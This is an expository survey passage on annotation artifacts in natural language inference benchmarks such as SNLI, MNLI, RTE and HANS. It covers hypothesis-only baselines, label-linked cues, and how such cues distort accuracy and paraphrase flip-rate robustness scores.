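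Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise for 8.8% of entailed hypotheses but only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since SNLI has nearly equal numbers of each label, a model that answers "entailed" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis would be right in about 96% of those cases (8.8 out of 9.2). The rule is partly legitimate, because a caption with some words removed usually remains true, and it covers only about 3% of all pairs. But a classifier that sees only hypotheses cannot use it, so SNLI contains more cues than that classifier's 69.0% score reflects.

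Gururangan and colleagues trace several of these habits to the instructions given to SNLI workers, which contained one worked example, for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Hypothesis in the instructions | Matching habit in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | There are animals outdoors. | General words, no number, "outdoors" |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | An added purpose |
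| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | An activity that rules out the one in the photo |

The match is close, and the example very likely influenced the workers. But the resemblance is the only evidence, since Gururangan and colleagues had no second group of workers who saw a different example, and "outdoors" is a natural word for describing holiday photos. The example also cannot explain the use of negation, the best-known cue for contradiction, because its contradiction contains no negative word. Time pressure is a better explanation for the negation. The task did not guide workers towards less obvious contradictions or reward them for finding any.

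Labels are harder to predict from hypotheses alone in MNLI than in SNLI, and estimates for MNLI have hardly changed in eight years. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored 53.9% on MNLI's hypotheses, the neural network in the table scored 55.5%, and a simple classifier based on words and word pairs in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* scored 54.3% in 2026. One possible reason for the lower scores is that MNLI covers ten genres. A sentence about someone sleeping contradicts most captions of active people, but it would contradict few sentences from a report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, one of MNLI's sources. However, the two datasets also differ in other ways, so the lower scores do not prove that the variety of genres was the cause.

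ANLI's workers tried to fool a strong model, which should have discouraged the usual shortcuts. The 2026 classifier still scored between 42.0% and 43.1% on the three rounds. Chance is 33.3% because the labels are balanced, and each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way because the test sets have about 1,000 pairs per round. The hypotheses therefore still contain cues to some labels. The larger RoBERTa model predicted more labels correctly, scoring 48.1% on the third round. Like SNLI's workers, ANLI's wrote each hypothesis for a target label, and the adversarial setup penalised only the cues that the model they were trying to fool already used.

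Some researchers concluded from such results that the datasets are unsuitable for testing entailment. Poliak (2020), in *Revisiting Recognizing Textual Entailment for Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, attributes this view to a 2018 keynote by the computational linguist Johan Bos, and rejects it. Poliak, who led the ten-dataset comparison, points out that the best models at the time did far better than a hypothesis-only classifier, scoring 89.3% against 69.0% on SNLI and 80.6% against 55.5% on MNLI. Those models must have used the premise, as he says, but not necessarily for inference, because a premise can also supply cues, as it does for hypotheses made by deleting words.

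### Pairs that people labeled afterwards

For the second group of datasets, the texts came first and people then judged how they were related. In MPE, the premise is a set of four captions of one photo, and the hypothesis is a simplified fifth caption of the same photo or a caption of a different one. SICK's sentences come from applying rules to existing captions, and ADD-1's sentence pairs differ by an adjective inserted or removed in front of a noun. Nobody set out to write a contradiction, so there was less opportunity for habits like describing a sleeping person. On all three datasets, the hypothesis-only network predicted the most common label every time, so it did no better than the majority baseline.

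That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Poliak found the same behavior on nearly all the datasets with 10,000 pairs or fewer and suggested that the network had too little data to learn from. Later work on SICK supports this explanation, since the larger, pretrained RoBERTa gained 4 points from SICK's hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Lai and Hockenmaier, who found that negation and word overlap predicted SICK's labels well. A hypothesis-only test can't detect word overlap because it leaves out the premise.

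A further problem with ADD-1 is that one label covers 85.3% of its test pairs. A classifier therefore gains accuracy from a cue only if the cue makes the other label more likely than not. A word that tripled the rarer label's probability, from about 15% to 44%, would be a strong cue, but the classifier's best guess would not change and its accuracy would stay at 85.3%.

MPE seems less affected by label-dependent artifacts, and its size is not the only reason. Among the words most strongly tied to one label in its development set, "sitting" and "woman" are the most frequent, but only 51% of the hypotheses containing "sitting" and 55% of those containing "woman" are contradictions. The corresponding words in SNLI all have shares above 80%.

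SciTail and JOCI are larger, and the network gained a little on both. Researchers formed each SciTail hypothesis by combining a school science question with a candidate answer. The published table lists the same score, 66.56%, for SciTail's development and test sets, although the most common label covers 50.4% of one and 60.0% of the other. One of the two scores may be a copying error, so the true gain is uncertain. Automatic systems produced JOCI's hypotheses, such as "The flooring is a horizontal surface". A classifier can label that sentence correctly from general knowledge whatever the premise, which may explain part of the gain on JOCI.

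### Pairs converted from other tasks

Researchers also make entailment pairs by converting data from other language tasks. For example, they can use a dataset that marks place names to pair every sentence that mentions Hong Kong with the hypothesis "Hong Kong is a location." Poliak ran the hypothesis-only test on eight more such datasets.

| Original task | Example hypothesis | Pairs (about) | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Gain |
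|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming people and places | Hong Kong is a location | 325,000 | 91.5 | 50.0 | 41.5 |
| Verb meaning (VerbCorner) | Something bad happened | 125,000 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 26.8 |
| Event factuality | The proposing did not happen | 48,000 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 19.1 |
| Whether a reported event happened (MV) | that thing might or might not have happened | 11,000 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 11.2 |
| Puns | Natalee heard a pun | 17,000 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 10.4 |
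| Relations between entities | Obama served as President of the United States | 25,000 | 64.8 | 59.5 | 5.3 |
| Sentiment | Yaseen liked the restaurant | 6,000 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Verb meaning (VerbNet) | The package moved | 2,000 | 46.3 | 53.7 | −7.3 |

The gain was largest on names because the classifier can memorise what a name refers to and ignore the sentence. "Hong Kong", for example, occurs 130 times in the training data and is a location every time. On the relations data, the network scored 64.8% without the premise, while a network of the same design scored 61.9% with it.

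SPR, from the first table, asks whether a participant in an event has a certain property, such as being aware of what happened. The hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%). Its gains over always giving the most common answer were largest for properties that the noun itself suggests. Accuracy rose from 59.9% to 88.7% for awareness, but by only 0.3 points for whether something moved. The network failed on hypotheses about "Some" or "Each side", where the noun is uninformative.

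"Hong Kong is a location" reveals its label through a fact about the world rather than an annotator's habit, as do SPR's hypotheses about sentient experts and campaigns. Poliak argues that such tasks may be unsuitable for conversion into entailment data.

DPR tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" comes with two hypotheses, one that replaces "they" with "dogs" and one that replaces it with "people". Each premise therefore appears with both labels, on nearly identical hypotheses, and the 2018 network, which read only hypotheses, stayed at chance. But each hypothesis repeats the rest of the premise, so a reader who knows that dogs are obedient can often choose the right one without the premise. The network had not learned such facts, and models that read both sentences did no better at the time. A current language model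 could well use such knowledge to score far above chance on the hypotheses alone.

### FrameNet+ and ungrammatical hypotheses

FrameNet+ is the clearest case in which grammar revealed the label. To build this collection of paraphrases, researchers automatically replaced words in sentences with candidates from a paraphrase database, and crowd workers judged how well each new sentence kept the original meaning. In 2017, White and colleagues turned these judgments into entailment pairs, with the original sentence as the premise and the edited one as the hypothesis. For each not-entailed pair, they used a replacement word that the crowd workers had rejected as a paraphrase in that context.

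White and colleagues' method produced some ungrammatical hypotheses because crowd workers could reject a word simply for being the wrong part of speech, and the method then inserted it anyway. With the premise "That is the way the system works", replacing "system" with "framework" gives an entailed hypothesis, and replacing "way" with "road" changes the meaning, as it should in a not-entailed pair. But replacing "works" with "creations" gives "That is the way the system creations", which is not a sentence. Poliak lists other ungrammatical examples, such as a city that remained "under their regulate" instead of "under their control".

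On FrameNet+, the hypothesis-only network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label, by 5.6 percentage points on the development set and 3.6 on the test set. According to the 2018 paper, nearly all of the gain came from the not-entailed examples, where the network was right 76.3% of the time, against a baseline of 56.8%. On entailed examples, it was right 44.2% of the time, against a baseline of 43.2%.

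This comparison is misleading because the two baseline figures are the shares of each label in the data. A model that always answered "not-entailed" would be right on all of the not-entailed examples and none of the entailed ones. A fairer baseline is a random guesser that answers "not-entailed" as often as the network did, which the published figures imply was on about 67% of pairs. That guesser would be right on 67% of the not-entailed examples and 33% of the entailed ones. The network beat it by about 9 points on the first group and 12 on the second, so the cue helped with both labels.

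To identify the cue, the researchers read 200 hypotheses, 50 for each combination of gold label and prediction, and checked their grammar.

| Gold label | Network's answer | Share of hypotheses that were grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| entailed | entailed | 88% |
| entailed | not-entailed | 68% |
| not-entailed | entailed | 38% |
| not-entailed | not-entailed | 20% |

Within each gold label, the network answered "entailed" more often when the hypothesis was grammatical. Weighting the four groups by their frequency in the development set, an estimated 77% of entailed hypotheses in the whole dataset were grammatical, compared with about 24% of not-entailed ones. A program that judged grammar perfectly and answered "entailed" only when the hypothesis was grammatical would then be right on roughly 76% of pairs. The best published model that read both sentences scored 80.5%. The estimate is rough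 because each group had only 50 hypotheses, but it suggests that the network's 62.4% on the development set greatly understated the artifact.

FrameNet+ was supposed to test whether models recognise paraphrases. Its flaws are one reason Poliak built a new paraphrase test, a forerunner of PaRTE, in his thesis.

### The PASCAL RTE data

Poliak took the examples for that test from the first three PASCAL RTE challenges, partly for their annotation quality and range of subjects, and to avoid the social stereotypes and hypothesis-only cues in data such as MNLI. The choice is reasonable given how annotators made the pairs. For the question-answering part of the first challenge, they turned a question and a system's answer, right or wrong, into a statement. For the paraphrase part, they applied a system's suggested paraphrase to a news sentence. A pair was entailed if the suggestion was correct and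 not entailed otherwise. The same procedure therefore produced the hypotheses for both labels, which makes label-specific wording less likely.

The limited direct evidence agrees. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, the classifier trained on RTE hypotheses labeled 132 of the 277 development pairs correctly, or 47.7%. That is worse than tossing a coin and worse than always giving the more common label, which covers 146 of the pairs, or 52.7%. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 277), or 3.0 points, so the 95% range for the true accuracy is about 42% to 54%. That rules out an artifact as large as SNLI's but not an advantage of 3 or 4 points over chance. The study used the version of RTE in GLUE, a collection of language tasks. That version merges several of the RTE challenges, so it is not exactly the data behind PaRTE.

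The same researchers fine-tuned four models on complete RTE pairs, then tested them without the premise. The models scored between 47.2% and 51.1%, so they had not learned useful cues from the hypotheses either.

Cues in the relation between the sentences are a different matter. Johan Bos and Katja Markert, one of the teams that noticed the word-overlap anomaly in the first challenge, describe in the PASCAL proceedings how they measured overlap. They gave each word of the hypothesis a weight that was higher for rarer words:

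overlap = (weight of words also in the premise − weight of words missing from it) / total weight

The score runs from −1, when the premise contains none of the hypothesis's words, to 1, when it contains them all. The best simple rule on the development set was to answer "entailed" for any score above 0.16. It was right on 59.4% of the development pairs and 55.5% of the 800 test pairs. The organisers calculated that a random guesser has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 54.6% on the test set, so word overlap carried a little information about the label.

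Bos and Markert found that a different rule worked best on the test set. It predicted entailment for overlap scores between −0.20 and 0.92, and not-entailment for scores above 0.92. For example, the premise "Lyon is actually the gastronomic capital of France" contains every word of the hypothesis "Lyon is the capital of France", so their overlap is 1, but the pair is not-entailed. Annotators had included many such traps. In SNLI, by contrast, a hypothesis that the premise contains whole is almost always entailed, so a model that learned this pattern from SNLI would be misled by the trap pairs in the first RTE challenge.

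Overlap was also more useful on some parts of the challenge than on others. Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca used BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures matching word sequences. Their predictions were right on 49.5% of all test pairs but on 70% of the pairs from news articles about the same event, which made up 19% of the test set. The organisers thought that similar-looking sentences in such articles usually mean the same thing.

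A team from the MITRE Corporation had difficulty carrying such a cue over to the RTE data. Their word-alignment model, trained on newspaper headlines and opening paragraphs, predicted whether a paragraph entailed its headline with roughly 80% accuracy, against a base rate of 60%. On the RTE development pairs, the alignment scores alone were barely better than chance. The team thought this was because the not-entailed RTE pairs share much of their content by design, while paragraphs that do not entail their headlines often share little with them.

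Later challenges seem to have been easier for simple methods. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* cites a 2009 thesis in which Bill MacCartney used a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and found the second challenge's test set roughly 4% easier than the first's and the third's roughly 9% easier. Word overlap may be more strongly linked to entailment in the later data, though the test sets could be easier for other reasons. A finding about overlap in the first challenge may therefore not hold for all three.

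Syntax can also be enough to determine the label. Lucy Vanderwende and two colleagues at Microsoft Research asked two linguists which of the 800 test pairs a perfect parser could settle from sentence structure alone. The linguists agreed that 295 pairs (37%) could be settled this way, and 49% with the help of a thesaurus. In a typical case, the premise mentions "the Alameda Central, west of the Zocalo" and the hypothesis states that the Alameda Central is west of the Zocalo.

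Comparing subjects and objects is part of inference, so this is not an artifact in itself, but the results are lopsided. Of the 295 pairs that the linguists settled without a thesaurus, they judged 217 not entailed and 78 entailed, and 284 of these answers matched the gold label. The test set has 400 pairs of each label, so about 63% of the pairs they left open (317 of 505) must have been entailed. A system that copied the linguists' 295 answers and answered "entailed" for everything else would have scored about 75%, while the systems that answered every pair scored between 49.5% and 58.6%. Vanderwende and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate all of the linguists' judgments, so 75% is an upper limit that assumes an ideal parser.

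### Hypotheses written by language models

Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak's 2025 results had already suggested this, since their ten-word classifiers exceeded 60% accuracy on model-written hypotheses. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* provides newer evidence of how much the instructions matter. Two models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for sentences from Wikipedia pages that date from September 2026 or later. For one set, the researchers gave the models MNLI's instructions and some MNLI pairs as examples. For the other, they told the models to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers then labeled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which everyone chose that label.

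A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the 168 pairs that language models wrote in MNLI's style, 11 points more than it scored on MNLI itself. The small sample makes the 65.5% uncertain by about 7 points, which is less than that difference. The language models apparently reproduced MNLI's label-dependent patterns more consistently than the crowd workers did. Of the contradictions in MNLI's style, 39% contained a negation word.

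On the 148 pairs written to avoid the cues, the same classifier scored 41.9% (± about 8 points), and none of the contradictions contained a negation word. The same two models wrote both sets, so the instructions explain most of the difference. But a classifier trained on MNLI can recognise only MNLI's cues, so the second set may still have cues of its own. Its hypotheses are longer, and nobody has trained a classifier on them to test whether length or anything else predicts the label. The filtering adds to the uncertainty, because volunteers are more likely to agree on obvious pairs.

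### Recent tests that use evidence passages

Some current datasets pose much the same task as textual entailment under different names. In BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering dataset, a model answers yes or no to a question using passages from the research literature, so the question serves as the hypothesis. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* presents BioASQ as a benchmark without hypothesis cues. A classifier given only the questions scored 64.5% on 248 recent ones, against 64.9% for always giving the more common answer. On the 1,271 older questions, however, the same kind of classifier had a macro F1 score of 0.61. This measure counts both answers equally, and always giving one answer cannot score above 0.5 on it. BioASQ's questions therefore probably contain weak cues that a test on 248 questions is too small to detect.

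In fact verification, the claim corresponds to the hypothesis and the evidence to the premise, and a third label, "not enough information", resembles neutral. Earlier research had found that classifiers could partly solve FEVER, a large fact-verification dataset, from the claims alone. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) examined the evidence instead. Dataset builders must decide what evidence to pair with each "not enough information" claim. They may leave the field empty, use an unrelated passage, or use a passage on the right topic that doesn't show whether the claim is true.

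Qiu and colleagues trained models on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and varied only the evidence paired with the label for insufficient evidence. A DeBERTa model trained with a fixed "no evidence" marker for that label recognised the marker perfectly in testing. However, it failed to recognise any of 54 related but insufficient passages, checked by human annotators, as insufficient, and gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3%. The model recognised 21.6% of these passages when trained on unrelated passages instead of the marker, and 69.1% when trained on closely related ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from 2024, handled such passages well when only prompted, but failed in the same way after fine-tuning on the marker.

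A classifier that reads only the claims would miss this artifact, because the claims are the same in every version. Qiu and colleagues added the deliberately crude marker themselves, so the experiment shows how such an artifact can arise, not how common it is in published datasets. Their remedy also has a drawback, because evidence close enough to the claim to remove the shortcut is more likely to make the label wrong. When two annotators checked 250 of the closely related passages, they found that 10.8% did not belong under "not enough information", in some cases because the passage supported or refuted the claim.

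## How artifacts raise or lower a robustness score

An artifact in a dataset distorts a robustness score only if three conditions hold at once.

1. The test pairs contain a cue, which goes with one label either in the test set or in the data the model learned from.
2. The model relies on the cue even though it can read both sentences.
3. The edit treats the cue differently from the rest of the text, by sparing it, removing it or adding one.

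A cue can raise a model's robustness score even if it doesn't predict the labels in the test set. Verma and colleagues trained most of their models on MNLI and tested them on RTE pairs. A model that had learned from MNLI to answer "contradiction" whenever a pair contains "not" would do the same on RTE. Rewording the rest of the pair would not change its answer, right or wrong, so the model would look stable when measured by flip rate.

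### Easy and hard items

To find out whether models rely on cues, researchers often score them separately on items where the cues help and items where they don't. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI and MNLI test sets into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier labeled correctly, and hard items, which it missed. Three neural networks trained normally on complete pairs scored 85–87% on SNLI overall, but 92–93% on the easy items and 69–73% on the hard ones.

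Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, divided the items by wording instead. They collected short phrases that occur in at least 50 training hypotheses and appear with one label more than 80% of the time (70% for MNLI). An item is easy if every such phrase in its hypothesis is associated with the gold label, and hard if none is. One hard item has the entailed hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." In the training data, "no" appears with contradiction 83% of the time and "his way" with neutral 82%.

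In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested RoBERTa and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on small samples of SNLI's original easy (276) and hard (285) items. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Models | Dataset | How the researchers split the items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks from 2018 | SNLI | Hypothesis-only classifier | 92.4–93.4 | 69.4–72.7 |
| Three networks from 2018 | MNLI | Hypothesis-only classifier | 85.2–87.6 | 55.8–64.4 |
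| BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa | SNLI | Label-linked phrases | 98.0–98.9 | 71.2–75.8 |
| BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa | MNLI | Label-linked phrases | 95.2–96.5 | 75.0–81.4 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI sample | Hypothesis-only classifier | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | SNLI sample | Hypothesis-only classifier | 96.3 | 85.6 |

The gap between easy and hard items is smaller for the newer models, but it remains. Gururangan and colleagues took it as a sign that models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap alone does not prove this, because hard items can be difficult for other reasons. For example, if an annotator mislabeled an item, both the hypothesis-only classifier and a good model will probably miss it, so labeling mistakes are concentrated among the hard items.

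Liu and colleagues provide better evidence. They removed every SNLI training pair that contained a phrase strongly linked to a label, which left 43.8% of the data, and retrained an older network called InferSent. They also trained the same network on a random subset with the same size and label mix. The network trained without the label-linked phrases scored 86.4% on easy items and 61.5% on hard ones, compared with 96.9% and 56.0% for the network trained on the random subset. The network had therefore been using the phrases, which helped it on easy items and misled it on hard ones.

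Accuracy on hard items is also not a clean measure of ability. If the cues on those items point to the wrong label, a model that uses them will score lower than it would on text with no cues. Hard items can also have artifacts of their own. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of "no". Once the contradictions that contain it are discarded, most of the remaining hypotheses with "no" are neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue against contradiction. The premise nouns that Feng and colleagues tested also work as cues on some hard items.

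Ignatev and colleagues suspected that word overlap was another such cue. They ranked the hypotheses for each premise by overlap, then labeled the highest as entailment and the lowest as contradiction. This rule was right on 44.6% of hard items and 39.1% of easy ones. With fewer than 300 items in each sample, the 5.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

*JustLogic* (2025) is a benchmark of computer-generated deduction problems that ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. A simple word-overlap rule separates "uncertain" from the other answers with 89.2% accuracy. When the researchers scored models only on items where the rule could not help, GPT-5.5's lead over the much older Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points. The artifact had raised weaker models' scores most, which made the gaps between models look smaller than they were.

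Inflated accuracy also lowers the highest possible flip rate, which is the sum of the error rates before and after the edit. In Ignatev and colleagues' samples, RoBERTa was wrong on 1.1% of easy items and 16.9% of hard ones. If a rewording left those error rates unchanged, RoBERTa could flip on at most 2.2% of the easy items but up to 33.8% of the hard ones. RoBERTa would therefore look very stable on a test set with mostly easy items.

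### Models that can ignore the premise often don't

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on complete pairs ignores the premise when it could predict the label without it. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on complete SNLI pairs reached 91% accuracy, and one fine-tuned on the hypotheses alone reached 70%. They then selected test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues to the label.

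For 300 of these items, Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premise to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts it because she is walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, she is sitting on the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. A model that had labeled the original from the hypothesis alone would repeat its answer and be wrong. One researcher wrote the new premises, and the other labeled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. Their labels agreed substantially (Cohen's kappa of 0.78).

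The table gives the accuracy of the RoBERTa model trained on complete pairs, in percent, with 50 items behind each figure.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73%, well below the model's 91% on ordinary test items but far above what a model that cannot see the premise could score. The word-based classifier scored only 16%, although it had access to both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger made the same kind of edit to 300 items from a related task, in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored 75–76% on these items. They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the premise but cannot show that it is.

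That conclusion is sound, but the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70% omits the weakest result. When a new premise changed an item's label from neutral to entailment, the model was right only 42% of the time and often still predicted neutral. The model may have treated the added details typical of SNLI's neutral hypotheses as a sign of neutral even after the new premise confirmed them. If so, it used the premise on most items but also relied on a hypothesis cue that favoured one label.

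Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* and got more mixed results. They replaced each premise with one drawn at random from another pair, then measured how often models changed their answer to neutral, or to not-entailed in the two-way task. A model that reads the premise should make this change, because unrelated sentences should get that label.

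| Training data | Share of answers that changed, in percent |
|---|---|
| RTE | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI (written by a language model and crowd workers) | 97.8–99.8 |
| MNLI | 46.9–81.8 |

The lowest MNLI figure is from a model that had barely learned the task, with 60.9% accuracy, but the next lowest figure is still only 64.3%. Whether models ignore the premise therefore depends a good deal on the dataset, and accuracy does not show whether they do. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences to the MNLI training data, T5-large kept its accuracy of 89.3%, but the share of answers it changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%.

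The test has limits, as its designers acknowledge. It covers only the pairs that the model did not initially label neutral (or not-entailed). It also can't detect reliance on word overlap. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that answered "entailed" whenever overlap was high would pass easily. The near-perfect RTE scores therefore show that the models used the premise, but not that they used it for inference.

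RTE may contain weak cues too. Elazar and colleagues also trained twelve models on only one sentence from each RTE pair. Eleven scored above 52.7%, the accuracy from always choosing the more common label, and the best reached 63.2%. The paper describes the sentence used as the first of the pair, which is the premise in the standard release of RTE, so a hypothesis-only baseline could have missed the cues.

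Ignatev and colleagues tried a simpler replacement, giving RoBERTa the premise "Something is happening" every time. RoBERTa still predicted the original label on 51.4% of easy items and 28.1% of hard ones, and they attribute this 23.3-point gap to cues in the hypotheses. Part of the gap comes from the different proportions of labels in the two samples. Their published accuracies imply that neutral was the gold label for about 32% of the easy sample and 25% of the hard one. Always answering "neutral", which is sensible given such a premise, would therefore produce a gap of 7 points. The remaining 16 points still suggest that RoBERTa followed cues on some items.

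### What the edit does to the cue

Suppose a model ignores the premise and answers "not-entailed" if the hypothesis contains "not" or a grammatical error, and "entailed" otherwise. The premise is "A nurse drove from Leeds to York on Monday morning."

| What the edit does | Original hypothesis | Edited hypothesis | Gold label | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cue intact | The nurse did not leave Leeds on Monday | On Monday, the nurse did not leave Leeds | not-entailed | not-entailed | not-entailed |
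| Removes the cue | The nurse did not leave Leeds on Monday | The nurse stayed in Leeds all Monday | not-entailed | not-entailed | entailed |
| Adds a cue for not-entailed | Someone travelled to York on Monday | Someone travel to York at Monday | entailed | entailed | not-entailed |
| Adds a cue for not-entailed | The nurse did not leave Leeds on Monday | The nurse not leave Leeds at Monday | not-entailed | not-entailed | not-entailed |

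An edit that leaves a label cue intact makes a model that relies on the cue look more robust than it is. A model that ignores the premise has a flip rate of zero on any test that rewords only premises, as 402 of PaRTE's 1,126 examples do. Models that rely partly on cues gain a smaller advantage. If a model flips on 20% of the pairs without a cue and on none of those with an intact one, its flip rate is 14% when 30% of the test pairs have a cue and 8% when 60% do, although the model is the same. Consistent with this, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* found that models handle damaged text better when the hypothesis reveals the label.

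When the edit removes the cue, the flip rate rises. The model is unstable on such pairs because its first answer depended on the cue, not because it failed to recognise a paraphrase, which is how the score is usually interpreted. The invented model never understood the original sentence, and its answer was correct only because the cue happened to match the label. Removing a cue can also correct a mistake. The model wrongly rejects "The nurse did not stay in Leeds all Monday", which is entailed, but accepts the paraphrase "The nurse left Leeds on Monday". This also counts as a flip, but it raises accuracy.

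An edit that introduces an artifact associated with one label flips predictions mainly on examples with the other label. The grammatical errors in the table change the model's answer on the entailed pair but only reinforce it on the not-entailed pair. A model could learn to associate such errors with non-entailment from FrameNet+, where ungrammatical hypotheses were mostly not-entailed. Verma and colleagues cite that artifact as their reason for having crowd workers check the grammar of PaRTE's paraphrases.

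Paraphrasing can also cause problems that a grammar check would miss. A paraphrase that spells out a short hypothesis makes it longer, and long hypotheses in SNLI are more often neutral. Rewording only one of the two sentences usually leaves them with fewer words in common, so a model that uses high overlap as a sign of entailment would switch from "entailed" to "not-entailed" on some pairs.

### One flip rate for two labels

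Since artifacts go with particular labels, the flips they cause or prevent can fall unevenly across labels, and a single flip rate hides this. Let πE and πN be the shares of entailed and not-entailed items in the test, and FE and FN the flip rates on each. The overall rate is the weighted mean:

F = πE × FE + πN × FN

The table applies this to three invented models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Flip rate on entailed items | Flip rate on not-entailed items | Overall, balanced labels | Overall, 80% entailed |
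|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 10 | 6.4 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.4 |

On balanced labels, A and B have the same overall flip rate, although A is four times as likely to flip on a not-entailed item as on an entailed one. If 80% of the items are entailed, A's rate falls to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4%, and A looks clearly more robust than B. The label mix can also reverse a ranking, as with C, which has a lower flip rate than A on balanced labels but a higher one when most items are entailed.

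Reporting flip rates separately for the two labels would expose A's weakness, but equal rates like B's do not show that the data are free of artifacts. For example, half of the not-entailed items might contain a "not" that the edit leaves unchanged. If B never flips on those items and flips on 20% of the rest, its rate on not-entailed items is still 10%, the same as on entailed ones. Detecting this artifact requires comparing items with and without the cue within each label.

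### Flips that disappear when labels merge

Merging neutral and contradiction into not-entailed has a similar effect, because it hides flips between the two. Figures from Arakelyan and colleagues show how much this can matter. They tested six models fine-tuned on MNLI on items the models had labeled correctly, giving each model five paraphrases of every hypothesis. They counted an item as changed if at least one paraphrase changed the prediction, so their rates are higher than they would be with a single paraphrase. They also counted separately the items on which the prediction switched between entailment and contradiction.

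Merging the labels would affect their MNLI results as follows. The figures are averages over the six models, as percentages of the items with each gold label.

| Gold label | Items that changed, three labels | Items that would still change, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Neutral | 14.3 | unknown, at most 14.3 |
| Contradiction | 11.2 | 3.7 |

Merging neutral and contradiction into one not-entailed label removes two thirds of the prediction changes on contradictions, because those predictions moved only to neutral. On SNLI, it removes three quarters, and the rate falls from 11.8% to 2.9%. Every change on an entailed item still counts, because the prediction still moves from entailed to not-entailed.

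Merging neutral and contradiction therefore lowers the flip rate only on not-entailed items, and can create a difference between the labels that was not there before. If neutral and contradiction items are equally common, the three-way MNLI flip rates for those two labels average 12.8%, close to the 13.4% for entailment. After merging, the rate is at most 9.0% on not-entailed items and still 13.4% on entailed items. Verma and colleagues merged their MNLI-trained models' answers in this way, so PaRTE's flip rates do not include changes between neutral and contradiction.

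## Tests on which models pass one label and fail the other

Averaging scores over the labels can hide a model's weakness, as merging the labels can. Several research groups have built tests that score each gold label separately. Some models that looked competent on average were almost always right on one label and almost always wrong on the other.

### Word overlap and the entailed label

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test of whether models treat word overlap as proof of entailment. The paper describes three shortcuts that would each lead a model to answer "entailed".

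| Shortcut | Condition for answering "entailed" | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise contains every word of the hypothesis | The banker near the judge saw the actor / The banker saw the actor | The doctors visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer / Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced / The lawyer danced |
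| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted / The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist / The actor slept |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that give entailed pairs and five that give not-entailed pairs, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The full set has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so word overlap is equally high for both labels. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis because it is implausible.

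HANS has only two labels because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the doctors visited the lawyer, the lawyer may or may not have visited the doctors. The four models had learned MNLI's three labels, so McCoy and colleagues counted answers of neutral or contradiction as not-entailed. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN uses a parse tree, and BERT was one of the best models of the time. The table gives their accuracies in percent, with the HANS figures averaged over the three shortcuts.

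| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not-entailed | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 2 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 6 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 12 | 55 |

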